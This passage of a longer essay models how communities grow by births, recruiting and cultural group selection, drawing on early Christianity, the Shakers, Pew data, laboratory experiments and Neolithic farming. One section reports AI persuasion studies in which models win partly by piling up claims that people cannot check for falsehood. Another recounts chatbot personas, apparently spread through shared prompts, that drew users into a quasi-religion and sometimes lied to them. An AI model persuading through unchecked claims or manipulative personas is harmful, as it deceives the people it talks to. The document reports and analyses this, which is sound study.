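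A blog post, *You can make future population decline* (2026), raises a serious problem with the result for total population. In Galiani and Sosa's simulations, the same US population shrinks when they divide it by race and grows when they divide it by religion. The post attributes this partly to the data. For race, they use 2023 birth rates, but for religion they use the number of children women had by the end of their childbearing years, which reflects earlier decades when fertility was higher. They also assume larger differences in fertility and retention between religions than between races.

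The blogger still finds the shift in population shares plausible, and it requires only a lasting difference in growth between groups. But ten generations is about 250 years, and a community's values can change a lot in that time even if its members stay. Some Haredi parents already choose schools that their leading rabbis oppose, and the larger Amish settlements often contain several subgroups. If the descendants of today's Haredim do become a majority of Israelis, they may disagree about work, schooling and family size much as Israelis do now.

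## How far can a community grow by recruiting, and does AI change that?

A community that grows by births must wait about twenty years for each new generation of adults, while one that recruits gains adults at once. Recruiting also suits Nozick's missionary utopians, who rely on persuasion. But recruits can leave again, and the more people a community recruits, the fewer outsiders remain to persuade.

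### Early Christianity

The best-known reconstruction of a religion growing from almost nothing is in the sociologist Rodney Stark's *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). According to *Book Review*, a post about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier scholars assumed that Christianity had spread through mass conversions, partly because they couldn't see how else it could have grown so large in under 400 years. Stark argued that steady compound growth was enough to explain its size.

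Stark assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and growth of 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year. That gives about 7,500 Christians in the year 100, 218,000 in 200, 6.3 million in 300 and 34 million in 350, more than half of the Roman Empire's roughly 60 million people. At this rate, a group of ten Christians needs to gain only four more in ten years. *The Rate of Christian Growth*, by the historian Bart Ehrman, explains that Stark found this rate believable because the Mormon church had grown about as fast.

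Both ends of the curve are guesses. Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, uses Stark's figures but calls the starting number arbitrary. The figure for 300 comes from a loose consensus that about a tenth of the empire was Christian by then. The church historian Adolf von Harnack thought an overall estimate nearly useless because the proportion varied so much between provinces, but in a footnote he estimated that the Christian share of the empire rose from 7% to 10% between 250 and 312. Stark's rate is the one that joins the two guesses, so the fact that his curve reaches 6 million isn't evidence for it. Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, starts with about 20 followers soon after Jesus's death and needs growth of 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312.

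Hopkins also calls the constant rate "merely an intellectual economy". Growth may have been fast at first and slower later, or the reverse, and it probably fluctuated, since many Christians deserted the church during persecutions. It's also unclear who counted as a Christian. Church leaders may have counted occasional visitors, rich patrons, and people who saw nothing wrong with still attending pagan sacrifices. Such people add to a community's numbers without doing much to spread its values.

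The curve also combines several sources of growth. As *What will revival look like?* notes, Stark argued that Christians survived epidemics at higher rates than pagans because they responded to them differently, so some of the growth came from fewer deaths. Emperors also intervened, persecuting Christians across the empire in the 250s and again after 303, then favouring them once Constantine had converted in about 312. On Stark's curve, roughly 24 million of the 34 million Christians in 350 had joined since then. His figures show how much modest, steady growth can achieve in three centuries, but they are poor evidence of how much a community can grow through persuasion alone.

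### The Shakers

The Shakers, a celibate Christian movement whose founders came to America from England in 1774, shrank when converts stopped coming. Deseret News' *The last Shakers* puts their membership at 5,000 at its peak, fewer than 1,000 by 1900 and 92 by 1936. One active community remains, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. Sister June Carpenter's death in November 2026 left two members, Brother Arnold Hadd and Sister April Baxter, and one novice, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026).

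For a time the Shakers partly made up for their lack of births by taking in orphans and children from destitute families. Commonweal reports that few of these children stayed as adults, and that stricter state laws later took away the Shakers' right to adopt. The Shakers are also reluctant to evangelize, and mostly wait for people to come to them.

People still join the Shakers, but few stay. Close to 30 people joined during Hadd's first 47 years as a Shaker and then left, according to the Sun Journal. That is nearly two arrivals every three years. If each had stayed for 40 years, the village would eventually have had about 25 members from this source alone. The size of a community without births is the number of people who join each year multiplied by the number of years they stay, so the Shakers' difficulty in keeping people has limited their numbers as much as their reluctance to seek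 converts. Even so, they have lasted for more than 250 years on converts and a few adopted children.

### Births and switching

Surveys can separate the two kinds of growth on a much larger scale. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) compares the religion people say they were raised in with their current one. It covers adults aged 18 to 54 in 117 countries and territories, home to 92% of the world's population.

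| Group | Left, per 100 raised in it | Joined, per 100 raised in it | Net change | Children per woman, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No religion | 7.5 | 24.2 | +16.7 | 1.7 |
| Christians | 17.1 | 5.5 | −11.6 | 2.7 |
| Buddhists | 22.1 | 12.3 | −9.8 | 1.6 |
| Muslims | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 | 3.1 |

Muslims grew fastest over the decade because they are young and have large families, and they gained almost nothing from people switching religion. Christians have high fertility but lost share because so many left, while people without a religion gained share despite having few children.

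The category that gained most from switching therefore mostly has no missionaries. Most of its new members are former Christians, who left a community without necessarily joining another. This counts against a simple version of the growth objection, which holds that under free movement the communities that recruit hardest grow most. Christianity includes some of the world's most active missionary churches, yet it had the largest net loss in the table.

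Births may still matter more in the long run. If 2.1 children per woman keep a population level, 100 Christian adults would raise about 129 successors, and switching would reduce these to 114. For 100 people without a religion, switching would increase the number of successors from about 81 to 94. So if these rates lasted, Christians would outgrow the unaffiliated over a generation, even though the Christian share fell during the decade. Low fertility takes a long time to shrink a population. China's fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, but its population began to shrink only three decades later, according to Pew Research Center. The rates will change, however, and the Haredi and Hutterite cases show how far a community's fertility can fall.

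The data also leave out much of the recruiting that the objection is about. Pew counts only moves between seven broad categories, so a Catholic who joins a small Pentecostal church with a demanding way of life isn't counted as a switcher.

### A ceiling on recruiting

Stark's curve would take in the entire empire by about 367, so growth had to slow at some point. The simplest model with a ceiling comes from epidemiology, where it describes infections that people can catch more than once. Leave out births and deaths, and let s be the share of the population that a community has recruited. When nearly everyone is an outsider, each member wins over b people a year, called the contact rate. This number falls in proportion as outsiders become scarcer. Each year a fraction c of the members leave, and they can be recruited again. Then

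rate of change of s = s × [b(1 − s) − c]

This has the same form as the earlier equation for departures from a fast-growing community, with the contact rate in place of the gap in growth rates. The share therefore settles at

s = 1 − c/b

provided that b is greater than c. Otherwise the community dies out.

If b is twice c, the community settles at 50% of the population. Doubling b raises this to 75%, and doubling it again raises it to 87.5%. Each doubling halves the number of people outside the community, so no increase in recruiting brings in everyone. Halving c raises the share at which the community settles as much as doubling b does.

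It is hard to infer the ceiling from early growth, because a small community grows at the rate b − c. Suppose that Stark's 3.4% a year came entirely from recruiting. If 1% of Christians left each year, b would be 4.4% and the ceiling 77%. If 5% left, b would be 8.4% and the ceiling 40%. A critic would therefore need to know what share of a fast-growing sect's members leave each year before predicting that it will take over.

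The model probably overstates how large a community can grow by recruiting, because it treats all outsiders as equally persuadable. In practice, the most receptive people tend to join first, and those who remain are harder to recruit.

### Rival recruiters

A competitor changes the result a great deal. Suppose communities A and B both lose 2% of their members a year and recruit only from people who belong to neither. A's contact rate is 8% and B's is 6%. A can replace its losses if at least 25% of the population is uncommitted, whereas B needs 33%. A therefore keeps growing after B has begun to shrink, and B eventually disappears, although it would have recruited two thirds of the population if A had not existed.

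So a modest advantage in recruiting can be decisive, much like a lasting advantage in birth rates. If the two communities have identical rates, they split 75% of the population in the same proportion they started with. If they also recruit from each other, only the net flow matters, and equally successful efforts cancel out.

B disappears only if both communities appeal to the same people. A silent monastery and a noisy commune may each attract people who would never consider the other, so neither can use up the other's recruits. A community can also survive on births, as the Amish do with hardly any converts.

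Communities that don't recruit are in a weaker position than B. In the model their members count as uncommitted, so they end up among the remaining 25% unless something makes them harder to persuade than everyone else. Nozick's existential utopians, who don't seek converts, would have to rely on their members' loyalty and on having children.

### What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

AI could raise the contact rate by making each conversation more persuasive or by making many more conversations possible. The best evidence on persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system for about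 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
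| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by the same group, had already found that supplying information was the most effective strategy.

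The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This weakens the case for treating recruiting as one of Nozick's filters. If recruiters can persuade people by making more claims, true or not, a community's growth is weaker evidence that it is a good place to live.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. An AI that changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which AI's effects on attitudes could be uncorrelated with its effects on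 political actions.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

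### From an opinion to a way of life

Changing a rating requires no sacrifice, and the donation came out of money the researchers had just provided. Someone who joins a community may have to give up a home, a career and most of their friends. Baxter first heard of Sabbathday Lake after buying a pack of hard cider. According to the Sun Journal, she visited several times over the following months, left the convent where she was living, and began a novice year. The community decides on full church membership only after five years. A fourteen-minute conversation might introduce someone to a community, but it could hardly replace the steps that follow.

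The experiments also paired people with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust, and communities often recruit through such people. A religious family that invites a lonely neighbour to dinner every week offers company that an AI can't replace by making more factual claims.

Fading effects are a smaller obstacle for a chatbot, which can talk to the same person every day at almost no cost. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the change or whether people would tire of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues propose testing this. A chatbot might also give recruits some of the company they would otherwise find in a congregation.

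*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) reports something like this among Reddit users who came to believe they had awakened a conscious personality in a chatbot, usually OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o. Many posted manifestos in its voice, founded online forums, and shared prompts that others could use to produce similar personalities. Lopez tried a few of these prompts, and about half worked. The posts had enough themes in common, especially spirals and machine consciousness, that Lopez calls the resulting quasi-religion Spiralism.

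These reports are anecdotes. Lopez searched by hand for accounts that fitted the pattern, so can't say how common it was or whether the users would otherwise have taken up some other mystical belief. It is also unclear how much shared doctrine there was. Lopez sees the relationship as often parasitic, while one commenter suggests that many users believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the talk of parasites had mostly been descriptive and discusses what it would predict.

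The movement spread quickly from April 2025 but was poor at keeping people. Some users left after a chatbot told them too blatant a lie. The movement also depended more heavily on a single supplier than most churches do, and its activity fell noticeably in August, probably because OpenAI withdrew the model for a few days.

### If every community has AI

If only one community had persuasive AI, it could overtake a stronger rival. If AI doubled B's contact rate from 6% to 12% while A's stayed at 8%, B could survive with only 17% of the population uncommitted, and A would disappear instead of B.

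If AI doubles both rates, A wins as before, but the uncommitted share falls from 25% to 12.5%. AI that is available to everyone therefore leaves the contest between recruiters much as it was and puts more pressure on communities that don't recruit. Equal access wouldn't relieve that pressure, because a community that doesn't want to convert anyone gets no recruits from a tool for converting people.

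A temporary advantage can also have lasting effects. If one community obtains a technology first and grows to three times the size of another, then in the model it stays three times as large once the second has the same technology and their rates are identical.

The doubled contact rate is an assumption, and the experiments give no way to estimate the true figure. Recruits won by AI may also leave sooner. If the departure rate doubles along with the contact rate, the ceiling stays the same and only turnover rises. AI can also persuade people to leave a community, or help doubtful members find work and housing outside it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs as well as to adopt them. A sect that relies on keeping its members ignorant of the alternatives may lose more members through AI than it gains.

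Reaching people may also be harder than persuading them. Platforms can block automated accounts, and most people won't give a stranger fourteen minutes unless they're paid. That would favour communities that can pay for attention, although cheap persuasion could help small groups that can't afford professional recruiters.

The companies that build the models can also influence recruiting by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. If they allowed appeals for charity but not recruiting for strict religious communities, those communities would face a disadvantage unrelated to their members' efforts or the common rules.

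## What kinds of society win when people can choose among them?

Births and recruiting determine how many people follow a community's customs, but the customs also affect how well the community works. Villagers who take turns clearing the irrigation ditch will eat better than those in a village where everyone leaves the job to others. In time the first village may outgrow the second or attract its families, or the second may copy the rota.

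Researchers call this cultural group selection. Customs spread because the groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, attract members from them, or are copied by them. Charles Darwin had the basic idea in *The Descent of Man*, where he argued that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Such a tribe is kind to its own members but also good at killing its neighbours. The growth objection would be less worrying if peaceful competition favoured kindness within groups without also favouring violence between them.

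### Four routes

Customs can spread between groups by conquest, faster growth, imitation or migration. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory, describes conquest and faster growth as processes that act on whole groups. One group defeats another, or has more children and fills empty land sooner, as farmers often did. Imitation and migration depend on individuals, who decide to copy the customs of a group that is doing well or to move there.

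A free-association framework forbids conquest but allows customs to spread through faster growth, migration and imitation. Imitation doesn't require growth. If one village adopts another's ditch rota, the custom has spread even though neither village has gained a member. A small community can therefore influence the future by having customs worth copying, and a slow-growing one can adopt whatever makes its neighbours prosper. It may copy the wrong thing, though, if its neighbours have good harvests because of better soil.

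### How cooperators can lose in every group and still gain

Cooperation is an obvious candidate for a custom that helps groups succeed, but the people who cooperate pay for benefits that everyone shares. Free riders, who take the benefits without paying, do better than cooperators in the same group. The multilevel Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, adds this loss within groups to any gain from competition between them:

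W̄ × Δp = Cov(Wⱼ, pⱼ) + E(Wⱼ × Δpⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of cooperators in group j, Wⱼ is the average number of successors per member of that group, and W̄ is the average across the whole population. Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The last term, E, is the average change inside the groups, weighted toward larger and faster-growing groups. The change in cooperation equals the effect of cooperative groups growing faster plus the effect of cooperators becoming a smaller share of their own groups.

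Successors can be children or people who learn someone's customs. Richerson (2003), following Price's approach, uses the term "group selection" for selection at any level above the individual where there are heritable differences.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Each person leaves one successor plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in their group, but cooperating reduces a person's own total by 0.2.

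| | Cooperators | Free riders | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Group A, after | 128 | 36 | 78% |
| Group B, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Group B, after | 20 | 96 | 17% |
| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 148 | 132 | 53% |

The share of cooperators falls in each group but rises overall, because the group with more of them grows by 64% and the other by 16%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.072 and the average change within groups is −0.032, which add up to 0.04. Dividing that sum by the average of 1.4 successors gives a rise of about 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

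If the two groups carry on separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 60% after five generations and then falls, because by then most people live in group A, where the share of free riders is still rising. For cooperation to last, something has to renew the differences between groups or stop the decline of cooperators within them. Customs are better suited to this than genes, because newcomers can learn local customs and members can punish those who ignore them.

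### Conquest in New Guinea

The best-known estimates of how fast groups eliminate each other come from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records to estimate how often clans disappeared. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans went extinct in each generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, where one anthropologist estimated that 35% of men died of war-related causes, 18% of clans went extinct every 25 years.

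These rates limit how fast a useful custom could spread. Suppose clans without the custom disappear at the median rate, clans with it never disappear, and all surviving clans split equally often to replace those lost. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then rises by a fifth each generation. The custom would take about 25 generations, or 630 years, to spread from 1% of clans to half. It would take about 300 years at the highest extinction rate and about 7,000 at the lowest.

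Real customs would spread more slowly, since clans also lose wars for reasons unrelated to any one custom. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that this kind of selection could not explain cultural changes that take less than about 500 to 1,000 years.

The extinction of a clan also rarely meant that its people died. Most members of a defeated clan scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives, presumably taking their habits with them. Clans that fought each other usually belonged to the same language group. If groups hardly differ, the covariance in the Price equation is close to zero, however many of them disappear.

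Turchin makes a similar argument about whole cultures. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that one culture seldom wipes out another there, despite constant fighting. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, where a few expanding peoples replaced their predecessors' languages across thousands of kilometres. Mountains and forest kept New Guinea's wars small, so the wars did little to select between cultures.

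### Moving to a better-run community

In the model Boyd and Richerson (2009) present in *Voting with Your Feet*, people tend to move from groups that are doing badly to groups that are doing well, and adopt the customs they find there. Customs that make a group attractive therefore spread even if the groups don't fight and all have the same birth rate.

If 3% of a poorer town's people move to a richer town each year and 1% of the richer town's people move the other way, the richer town eventually holds three quarters of their combined population. The better custom predominates, but the worse one survives because some people always have reasons to move that are unrelated to how well a town is run.

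This result requires newcomers to adopt local customs. In Boyd and Richerson's model, if they do so quickly enough to keep the groups distinct, the attractive customs always end up in the majority without eliminating the others. If migration mixes the groups faster than newcomers learn, the outcome also depends on how many people followed each custom at the start, so a less attractive custom can win because it began as the more common one. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a paper on how migrants adapt, likewise states that migration without acculturation breaks down the differences between groups.

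Free movement in Nozick's framework lets people leave a badly run community, but it could also fill a well-run one with people who keep the habits that ruined the last place. A community can protect itself by choosing its entrants or making them wait, as the Shakers do, but these barriers make it harder for outsiders to escape to somewhere better.

Evidence that migration has spread good customs is thin. On Bali, farmers share water through cooperative irrigation societies called subaks, many of which coordinate their planting. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* finds it plausible that farmers moved to places where this worked well, but finds little evidence that they did, partly because the pattern of land rights may have limited where they could go.

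### An experiment with free choice

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) created the missing conditions in a laboratory. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven separate groups of 12, and everyone chose between two communities at the start of each round. Gürerk (2007) gives a full account in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*.

Each participant received 20 money units and decided how many to contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. If everyone contributed everything, each would end up with 32 units instead of 20. But in a community of ten, a member got back only 0.16 of each unit he contributed, so he earned the most by contributing nothing while others contributed.

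Everyone then received another 20 units. In one community, members could spend some of these units to punish or reward each other in response to what they had seen. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target, and each unit spent on a reward gave the target one. The other community had no sanctions.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
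| Share of participants, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution out of 20, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution out of 20, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

In the first round, members of the sanctioning community earned less on average than members of the other community (38.1 units against 44.4) because they punished free riders heavily. But free riders learned to contribute or stayed away, and from the fifth round onwards the highest contributors in the sanctioning community earned more than free riders in the other one. Higher earnings drew participants to the sanctioning community. When they moved there, 80% of them raised their contributions, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

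Most newcomers also began punishing others immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving that to somebody else. By the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned only slightly less (under 2%) than those who didn't. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues had built a theory on this small disadvantage in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). Earlier models suggested that unrelated people could sustain cooperation that required individual sacrifice only in small groups. But while a cooperator gives up the same amount every time, a punisher gives up less as free riders become rare, so even weak competition between groups may be enough to keep people punishing.

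Gürerk also reports two follow-up experiments. In one, a community that could only reward its members did poorly, as contributions started fairly high and then fell. In the other, participants who saw the results of earlier sessions before they began were less reluctant to join a community with punishment, and they reached full cooperation sooner and with less punishment. This supports Nozick's hope that people who can consult records of how other communities fared will filter out the bad ones faster.

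The main result held up in a large repetition. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reports the same experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. (It gives the original's last-round contribution without sanctions as 3.2 units, where Gürerk gives zero.) Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for success. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning community's higher earnings could have been due to chance. The early reluctance didn't recur, as more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose the community with sanctions from the start.

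People who can choose freely therefore don't necessarily move to the most permissive community. They may prefer strict rules if strictness makes other people reliable. But the experiment made choosing unusually easy, because leaving was free, everyone could see how both communities were doing, and success meant money for all of them. Boyd and Richerson argued in an earlier paper that punishment can uphold almost any custom, including a useless or cruel one. In the laboratory, a community that punished the wrong people would soon have lost its members, but a sect whose members have no savings or friends outside might not.

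The participants also could not harm the other community. The winning community was good at making its own members cooperate, but the study could not show whether it would have treated its neighbours well.

### Does free association make people more moral?

Customs and punishments can make selfish people cooperate, but selection may also act on what people want. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which motives would survive if people meet in pairs and the motives that earn higher payoffs spread. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff to someone who does x when the other person does y. Alger and Weibull find that evolution favours people who act as if they were maximizing

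(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

The first part is a person's own payoff, given what the other person does. The second is the payoff he would get if both people acted as he does. Alger and Weibull compare this second part to Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. A person with k equal to 0 is purely selfish, and one with k equal to 1 cares only about doing what would be best if everybody did it.

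Suppose that helping always lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3, so that two people who help each other each gain 2. Someone who gives the loss of 1 a weight of 1 − k and the gain of 2 from mutual help a weight of k will help if 2k is greater than 1 − k, that is, if k is greater than one third.

The value of k that survives depends on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, the difference between a person's chance of meeting a certain type if he belongs to that type and his chance if he doesn't. The index is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. The stable k equals the index.

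To see why, imagine a few newcomers who do x in a population where everyone else does y. If the index is 0.4, the newcomers meet each other in 40% of their encounters and residents in the other 60%. Their average payoff is then 0.6 × π(x, y) + 0.4 × π(x, x), which is what a resident with k equal to 0.4 already tries to maximize. The newcomers therefore can't do better than the residents, so they can't spread.

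Free association might raise the index, since people who share values would live and work together, but it also gives selfish people good reason to join moral communities. They may be hard to spot, since each person's motives are private in Alger and Weibull's model. Alger and Weibull mention religion and values among the reasons similar people meet, but their model fixes the pattern of meetings in advance, and nobody in it chooses a community.

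Gürerk's experiment suggests that letting people choose a community separates the more cooperative from the less cooperative only at first. In the first round, 48% of those who chose the community with sanctions contributed at least 15 units, compared with 11% in the community without them. By the last round nearly everyone was in the community with sanctions, so membership revealed little about a person's character, and the threat of punishment kept contributions high.

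Sorting is more likely to last if members can turn people away. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes this as partner choice, in which people who can choose their partners select for cooperative traits in one another. It also helps if people can see each other's character. Alger and Weibull's survey of the field, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), concludes that pure selfishness is unstable in almost all games when people know each other's preferences. But the motives that replace it need not be kind, because a reputation for spite can also be an advantage.

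Even a high index may do little for outsiders. Members of a community formed around shared values mostly interact with people who share those values within it, but not when they trade or quarrel with other communities. If people can behave differently in the two settings, the same reasoning that supports morality within the community predicts something closer to selfishness toward outsiders.

### Favouring one's own

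*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, 2006) describes a simulation that produces this double standard. Simulated people live on a grid and inherit one of four colours, along with one rule for whether to help neighbours of their own colour and another for whether to help neighbours of other colours. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. Children settle next to their parents and usually inherit their colour and rules. After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the population help only their own colour, compared with the one quarter expected if all four possible combinations of rules did equally well.

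People who help only their own colour gain their advantage at the borders between colours, where they receive help that they don't return. Everyone starts each round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Suppose a red person who helps only reds has two neighbours like himself and two blue neighbours who help everyone. He receives help from all four and helps two, so his chance rises to 22%. A blue person who helps everyone, with two neighbours like himself and two reds who help only reds, receives help from two and helps four, so his chance is only 14%. Away from the border, where all four neighbours are the same colour, both kinds of people have a 20% chance.

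Purely selfish people also lose to those who favour their own colour, because the selfish don't help each other. So cooperation within a colour spreads together with indifference to other colours. The colours are arbitrary, but children live near their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour is likely to be a relative with the same rules.

None of this behaviour breaks the framework's rules, because refusing to help somebody is not force. A community could hire, lend and give only within its own membership while accepting other people's charity. The simulation has no migration between groups, though, and its people can't refuse help to those who never return it. If neighbours could refuse, the reds would lose their advantage. A community that treated outsiders coldly might also find it harder to recruit them.

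### How much does group selection explain?

Many researchers think group selection explains little about human cooperation. Richerson defends it, but his later review with colleagues lists several rival explanations, including reciprocity and kin selection, which favors helping relatives who share one's genes. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that cultural change is too unlike natural selection for the comparison to be useful. People design institutions deliberately, whereas mutations are random, and an empire's success usually means its size or power, not the number of copies it leaves.

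These criticisms matter more for the history of human nature than for the growth objection, which doesn't depend on whether anyone planned the customs that spread or on what the process is called.

A technical criticism is more relevant to free association. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, point out that models usually assume that every group competes equally with every other. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and cooperative groups tend to be near one another, then cooperative groups often compete with each other, and cooperation spreads less easily than the standard models predict. Competition for land is local in this way, but competition for members or imitators need not be, since people can move to a distant community or copy one they have only read about.

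### What each route rewards

When groups compete by conquest, selection favors aggression directly, and it favors cooperation within a group to the extent that it helps the group fight. A framework that prevents war, if somebody can enforce it, therefore removes the strongest reason to expect the combination of loyalty and violence that Darwin described.

A community grows faster when its members cooperate in ways that help them raise children or settle land. Generosity to outsiders doesn't speed its growth, and Hammond and Axelrod's simulation suggests that such generosity can put it at a disadvantage. Where land is scarce, a community gains by displacing its neighbours, and under peaceful rules it would have to outbid them.

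When people imitate other communities, they copy whatever appears to succeed. They will copy honest dealing if it makes a community rich, but they may copy raiding or cheating instead if that is how a community got rich. The economist Friedrich Hayek relied partly on imitation to explain how market rules spread.

Migration gives the best reason for optimism, because a community has to offer a life that people want in order to attract migrants. It also has an incentive to treat newcomers fairly, unless it is so attractive that it can do well while turning most of them away. But migrants judge a place by how they expect to live there, and may not ask whether its wealth came at the expense of people elsewhere.

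Under peaceful rules, the communities that people would choose have an advantage in migration and imitation, while those that have the most children or seek the most land have an advantage in growth. Either kind can prevail. In the earlier example of departures, the faster-growing community could keep a majority even though it steadily lost members to neighbours that those who moved considered better places to live.

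## What happened to slower-growing societies when farmers and settlers expanded?

Farmers began spreading across Europe about 8,600 years ago, into land where people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, British and American settlers occupied much of North America and Australasia. In both cases the newcomers multiplied and the earlier inhabitants lost most of their land. But no common authority prevented either side from using force, so population growth may explain only part of the loss.

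### The wave of advance

In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the dates of 53 early farming sites and found that farming had crossed Europe at about 1 km a year. They explained this speed with a model from population biology, the wave of advance. Farming families at the edge of the settled area have many children, who set up their own farms a short distance away in any direction. Those who happen to move outwards find room to grow, so the edge advances steadily. Fort (2025), in *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions*, gives the formula for its speed:

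speed = 2 × √(r × D)

Here r is the population's growth rate where land is plentiful, and D measures how far people disperse. If everyone moves the same distance, D is the square of the distance between a parent's birthplace and a child's, divided by four times the length of a generation. If the population grows 2% a year and D is 12.5 square kilometres a year, the edge advances 1 km a year. That value of D corresponds to a move of about 35 km per generation.

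Measured speeds fit the model well. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) estimates from 735 sites that farming spread at 0.6–1.3 km a year. Its version of the model, which allows for the years children live with their parents, predicts 0.6–1.1 km a year. At this pace, farming took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe.

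The farmers didn't need expansionist values to spread, since each family only had to find fields within a few days' walk. The speed of the advancing edge is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so doubling the growth rate makes the edge move only 41% faster.

Foragers already lived on the land ahead of the farmers, though the basic formula treats it as empty. The farmers' advance slowed from about 1.6 km a year to almost nothing between the Balkans and northern Germany. Fort shows that competition for space explains this slowdown reasonably well, because foragers became more numerous along the route. Some foragers also took up farming, which would speed up the advance. Fort calculates that this accounts for at most 48% of the speed across Europe, leaving at least 52% to the farmers' own growth and movement.

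### Did farmers grow faster than foragers?

The model assumes rapid growth at the edge, but farmers may not have grown faster than foragers in the long run. In *Agriculture, Population Growth, and Statistical Analysis of the Radiocarbon Record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) used the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period as a rough index of population. They found that forager populations in what is now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year over several thousand years, the same rate as European societies adopting farming.

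A population growing at 0.04% a year takes over 1,700 years to double. If the farming population at the edge of the expansion had grown that slowly, farming would have spread at about 0.14 km a year and taken seven times as long to cross Europe.

Both findings can be true if farmers grew quickly on new land and stopped once they had filled it. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure related to the number of people who have children, was about five times the foragers'. At 2% a year, a population grows fivefold in about 80 years. Spread over 5,000 years, the same increase averages 0.03% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the foragers' growth.

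Zahid and colleagues' result therefore counts against the idea that farming populations always grew faster, but not against the wave of advance. They also compared people on different continents, so the Wyoming foragers did not live near the European farmers. The farmers' lasting advantage was probably that they could support more people on the same land. A brief difference in growth rates can permanently change the mix of a population if it leaves one group five times as dense as the other.

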